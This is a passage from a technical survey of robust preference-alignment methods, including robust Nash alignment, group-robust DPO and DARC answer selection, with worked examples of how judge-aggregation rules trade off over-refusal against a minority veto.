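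Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address uncertainty about the preferences more directly. They start with an estimated probability $p^*_{ij}$ that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. They then consider every set of probabilities close enough to the estimates:

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^*_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^*_{ij}}\Big]\le\rho .$$

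This collection is the *ambiguity set*, and $\rho$ is its radius. The sum on the left is the *Bernoulli-KL divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. Because $\rho$ limits the total across all comparisons, an adversary can change a single comparison a lot or many comparisons a little.

Changing a 55% preference to 45% requires a KL divergence of 0.0201, so a radius of about 0.02 is enough to reverse it. Making the same preference a tie requires only 0.005, while turning a 75% preference into a tie requires 0.144. The adversary will therefore reverse narrow preferences first. For one comparison near 50%, a radius of 0.02 is roughly the uncertainty that remains after 100 votes.

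The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{p\,\in\,\text{ambiguity set}}\;J(\pi,\pi';p),$$

where $J$ is the win rate under preferences $p$, adjusted by KL penalties for both policies. Exact solutions are generally impractical, so Ahmed and colleagues use an approximate game with four players:

- The main policy tries to win comparisons.
- A rival policy tries to beat it.
- An adversary shifts the preference probabilities against the main policy.
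- A price rises when the adversary exceeds the budget and falls when it stays within it.

The penalty works like the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but it limits the adversary instead of the policy's average cost. For a finite list of answers and suitable settings, the researchers prove that their algorithm comes close to the best worst-case result. Without a further assumption, however, the bound on the gap includes a term of at least $\rho/(4\beta)$. With $\rho=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, both of which appear in their smallest experiments, that minimum is 1, the entire range of a win rate. They say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

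The smallest experiments used 60 artificial games, each with three answers whose preferences formed a cycle. One of the three preferences was 1.5 to 4 points above 50%, and the other two were 25 to 40 points above. Compared with ordinary Nash learning, training with a radius of 0.2 raised the worst-case value in every game, by 0.031 on average. But policies trained for too much uncertainty, with a radius of 0.4, did worse than ordinary Nash learning when the actual radius was 0.05 or 0.1.

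In a larger experiment, the researchers simulated three groups of annotators who preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. They varied the mix of groups and compared the robust policy with the ordinary one. Counting any lead as a win, the robust policy was preferred under at least 77% of the mixes in every setting they tabulate. The share of mixes it won was highest for the smallest training radius.

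### Three outside judges

The experiment most relevant to judge disagreement trained Qwen-1.5B to summarise posts from TL;DR, a standard data set, using preferences from another model, PairRM. Three LLM judges not used in training then compared, on 1,000 prompts, the robust policy's summaries with those from ordinary Nash learning.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 | Lowest |
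|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 61.5% |

The robust policy won clearly in five of the six comparisons and roughly tied in the other. The larger radius gave the better result under the least favourable judge, though the smaller one did better under DeepSeek-R1. These results are better evidence about the effect of changing judges than Horwitz and colleagues' results, because the judges come from three model families and none was used to train the policy.

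However, the robust method also trains its opponent separately, whereas the ordinary method uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference model as the opponent. The adversarial preferences may therefore not account for the whole gain. Neither language task tested safety. A judge of summaries may assess accuracy or length, but it rarely has to decide whether a useful answer is too dangerous to give.

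A small ambiguity set would not cover that kind of disagreement. Suppose the estimated preference for the detailed firing-circuit answer over the cautious one is 70%, but a safety-minded judge would choose the detailed answer only 10% of the time. The distance from 70% to 10% is 0.79, almost 16 times the larger radius in the summarisation test. A radius large enough to allow that shift would also let the adversary reverse dozens of narrower preferences, including many that the safety-minded judge shares. Small radii protect against poorly measured preferences, but handling judges with different values requires a method that tracks which judge or group gave each verdict.

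### Training for the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, used such labels two years earlier. They calculate a separate DPO loss for each group and train the policy to reduce the largest one:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\text{data from group }g).$$

The algorithm gives every group a weight. After sampling a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups that the policy keeps serving badly therefore gain influence. The calculation corrects for group size, so a small group isn't neglected merely because its comparisons are sampled less often.

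Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who always prefer the detailed firing-circuit answer, and 20% from people who always prefer the cautious one. Ordinary DPO would fit an 80% preference for the detailed answer, with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The group-robust method would fit a 50% preference, with a loss of 0.69 for each group, even if the minority supplied only 1% of the labels.

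This example assumes that the policy cannot tell the groups apart. Ramesh and colleagues identify the group in the prompt, so their policy can learn to answer each group differently. The worst-case objective then mostly directs training towards groups whose preferences are harder to learn, and need not force a compromise between groups. But a developer can do this only if each user's group is known when they use the model, and someone who wants to make a bomb is unlikely to disclose it.

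In tests with opinion data from different countries and populations, the researchers report a significant improvement for the worst-served groups and smaller differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be "overly conservative" and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

### Choosing among finished answers

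A developer can also apply a risk measure without retraining the model. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several answers to a prompt, then chooses the one with the highest entropic value across ratings. An answer's *risk premium* is its average rating minus its entropic value. In the opening example, the premium is 0 for the steady answer and 0.30 for the divisive one. One version of DARC rejects answers whose premium exceeds a limit. Another, DARC-ε, takes all the answers whose entropic values are close to the best and picks the one with the least disagreement.

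Asking several people to rate every answer would be far too slow for a chat product, so DARC instead rewords each answer and measures how much a reward model's score changes. In a test, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among human raters, but the correlation fell to 0.41 after adjusting for length and average reward. The measure can identify many divisive prompts but can't precisely measure how divisive they are. The rewording added only 1.5% to 3.2% to response time.

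Human raters scored the chosen answers on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. The comparison rule picks the answer with the highest estimated average.

| Prompts | Selection rule | Average rating | Disagreement between raters | Average over worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most divisive fifth | Highest average | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
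| Most divisive fifth | DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

Caution raised the average as well as the worst results. This may be because the answer with the highest estimated score is often overrated, and disagreement among raters helps identify such answers. On the prompts with the least disagreement, 80 of 100 comparisons between the two rules were ties, so DARC-ε changed little where raters agreed.

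DARC can also combine several reward models, with a second entropic formula that gives the least favourable model extra influence. With three reward models, DARC-ε beat the comparison rule on 296 of 500 prompts and lost on 36. The same three models selected and scored the answers, so this is weaker evidence than the human ratings. Those ratings measured satisfaction, not safety. Like any selection rule, DARC can choose only from the answers it receives, so it cannot return a checklist for the firing-circuit request if every candidate contains the full calculation.

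### The veto objection

If training optimizes for the least satisfied judge, a single strict or faulty judge might control the result. Suppose five judges score two responses to the firing-circuit request from 0 to 1. Four give the supplier checklist 0.8 and a bare refusal 0.3. The fifth considers any help dangerous and gives the checklist 0.1 and the refusal 0.9.

| Rule | Checklist | Bare refusal |
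|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| CVaR, worst two judges | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Entropic, strength 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Entropic, strength 10 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| CVaR, worst judge | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Under the most cautious rules, the fifth judge overrides the other four and the model refuses. But a veto can also count against refusal. If one of the other four judges gave the refusal 0, the checklist would win under every rule in the table. Including judges of usefulness on the panel therefore limits over-refusal, but it can also lead the model to give whichever answer no judge strongly dislikes.

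The simplest remedy in the table is a milder rule. CVaR over the worst two judges limits each judge to half the weight. An ambiguity set over the judges' weights has a similar effect. With a KL radius of about 0.1 around equal weights, one judge's share can rise from 20% to at most 40%. The checklist's worst possible score is then 0.52, still above the refusal's ordinary average. A developer still has to choose the limit, which determines how much protection a real minority gets.

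Some judges give low scores to everything. DARC rescales each reward model's scores within a prompt, so a judge that takes 0.3 off every answer has no extra influence. But rescaling can exaggerate tiny differences between a judge's scores, and it would not help with the fifth judge above, who ranks the answers differently.

In worst-case training, a judge who chooses at random can do more damage than a strict one. For example, group-robust DPO might train on one group that always prefers answer A to answer B and another that picks at random. If the policy cannot tell the groups apart, the random group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the policy treats A and B as equally good. Any movement towards A raises that loss, so the policy that minimizes the worst group's loss learns nothing from the consistent group.

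A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group alone. The random group's loss can never fall below 0.69, so only the excess over 0.69 would count against the policy. The worst-case solution would then be an 80% preference for A, where the excess loss is 0.22 for both groups. However, the developer must first estimate the lowest achievable loss for every group, which may require training a separate policy for each.

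This correction does not work for a judge who is consistently wrong. A judge who rejects every answer that mentions a battery is predictable, so the method would protect that preference as much as a well-founded one. Weighting judges by reliability would reduce this judge's influence, but it would also reduce that of a principled minority, so the developer first has to find out why the judge objects.

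For some requests, a developer may want to let any one judge veto an answer. If four judges see nothing wrong with an answer about nerve agents but a fifth, a chemist, says it supplies a missing step, the chemist's verdict should probably prevail. The same rule would withhold the harmless checklist in the firing-circuit request whenever one of the five judges misread it.
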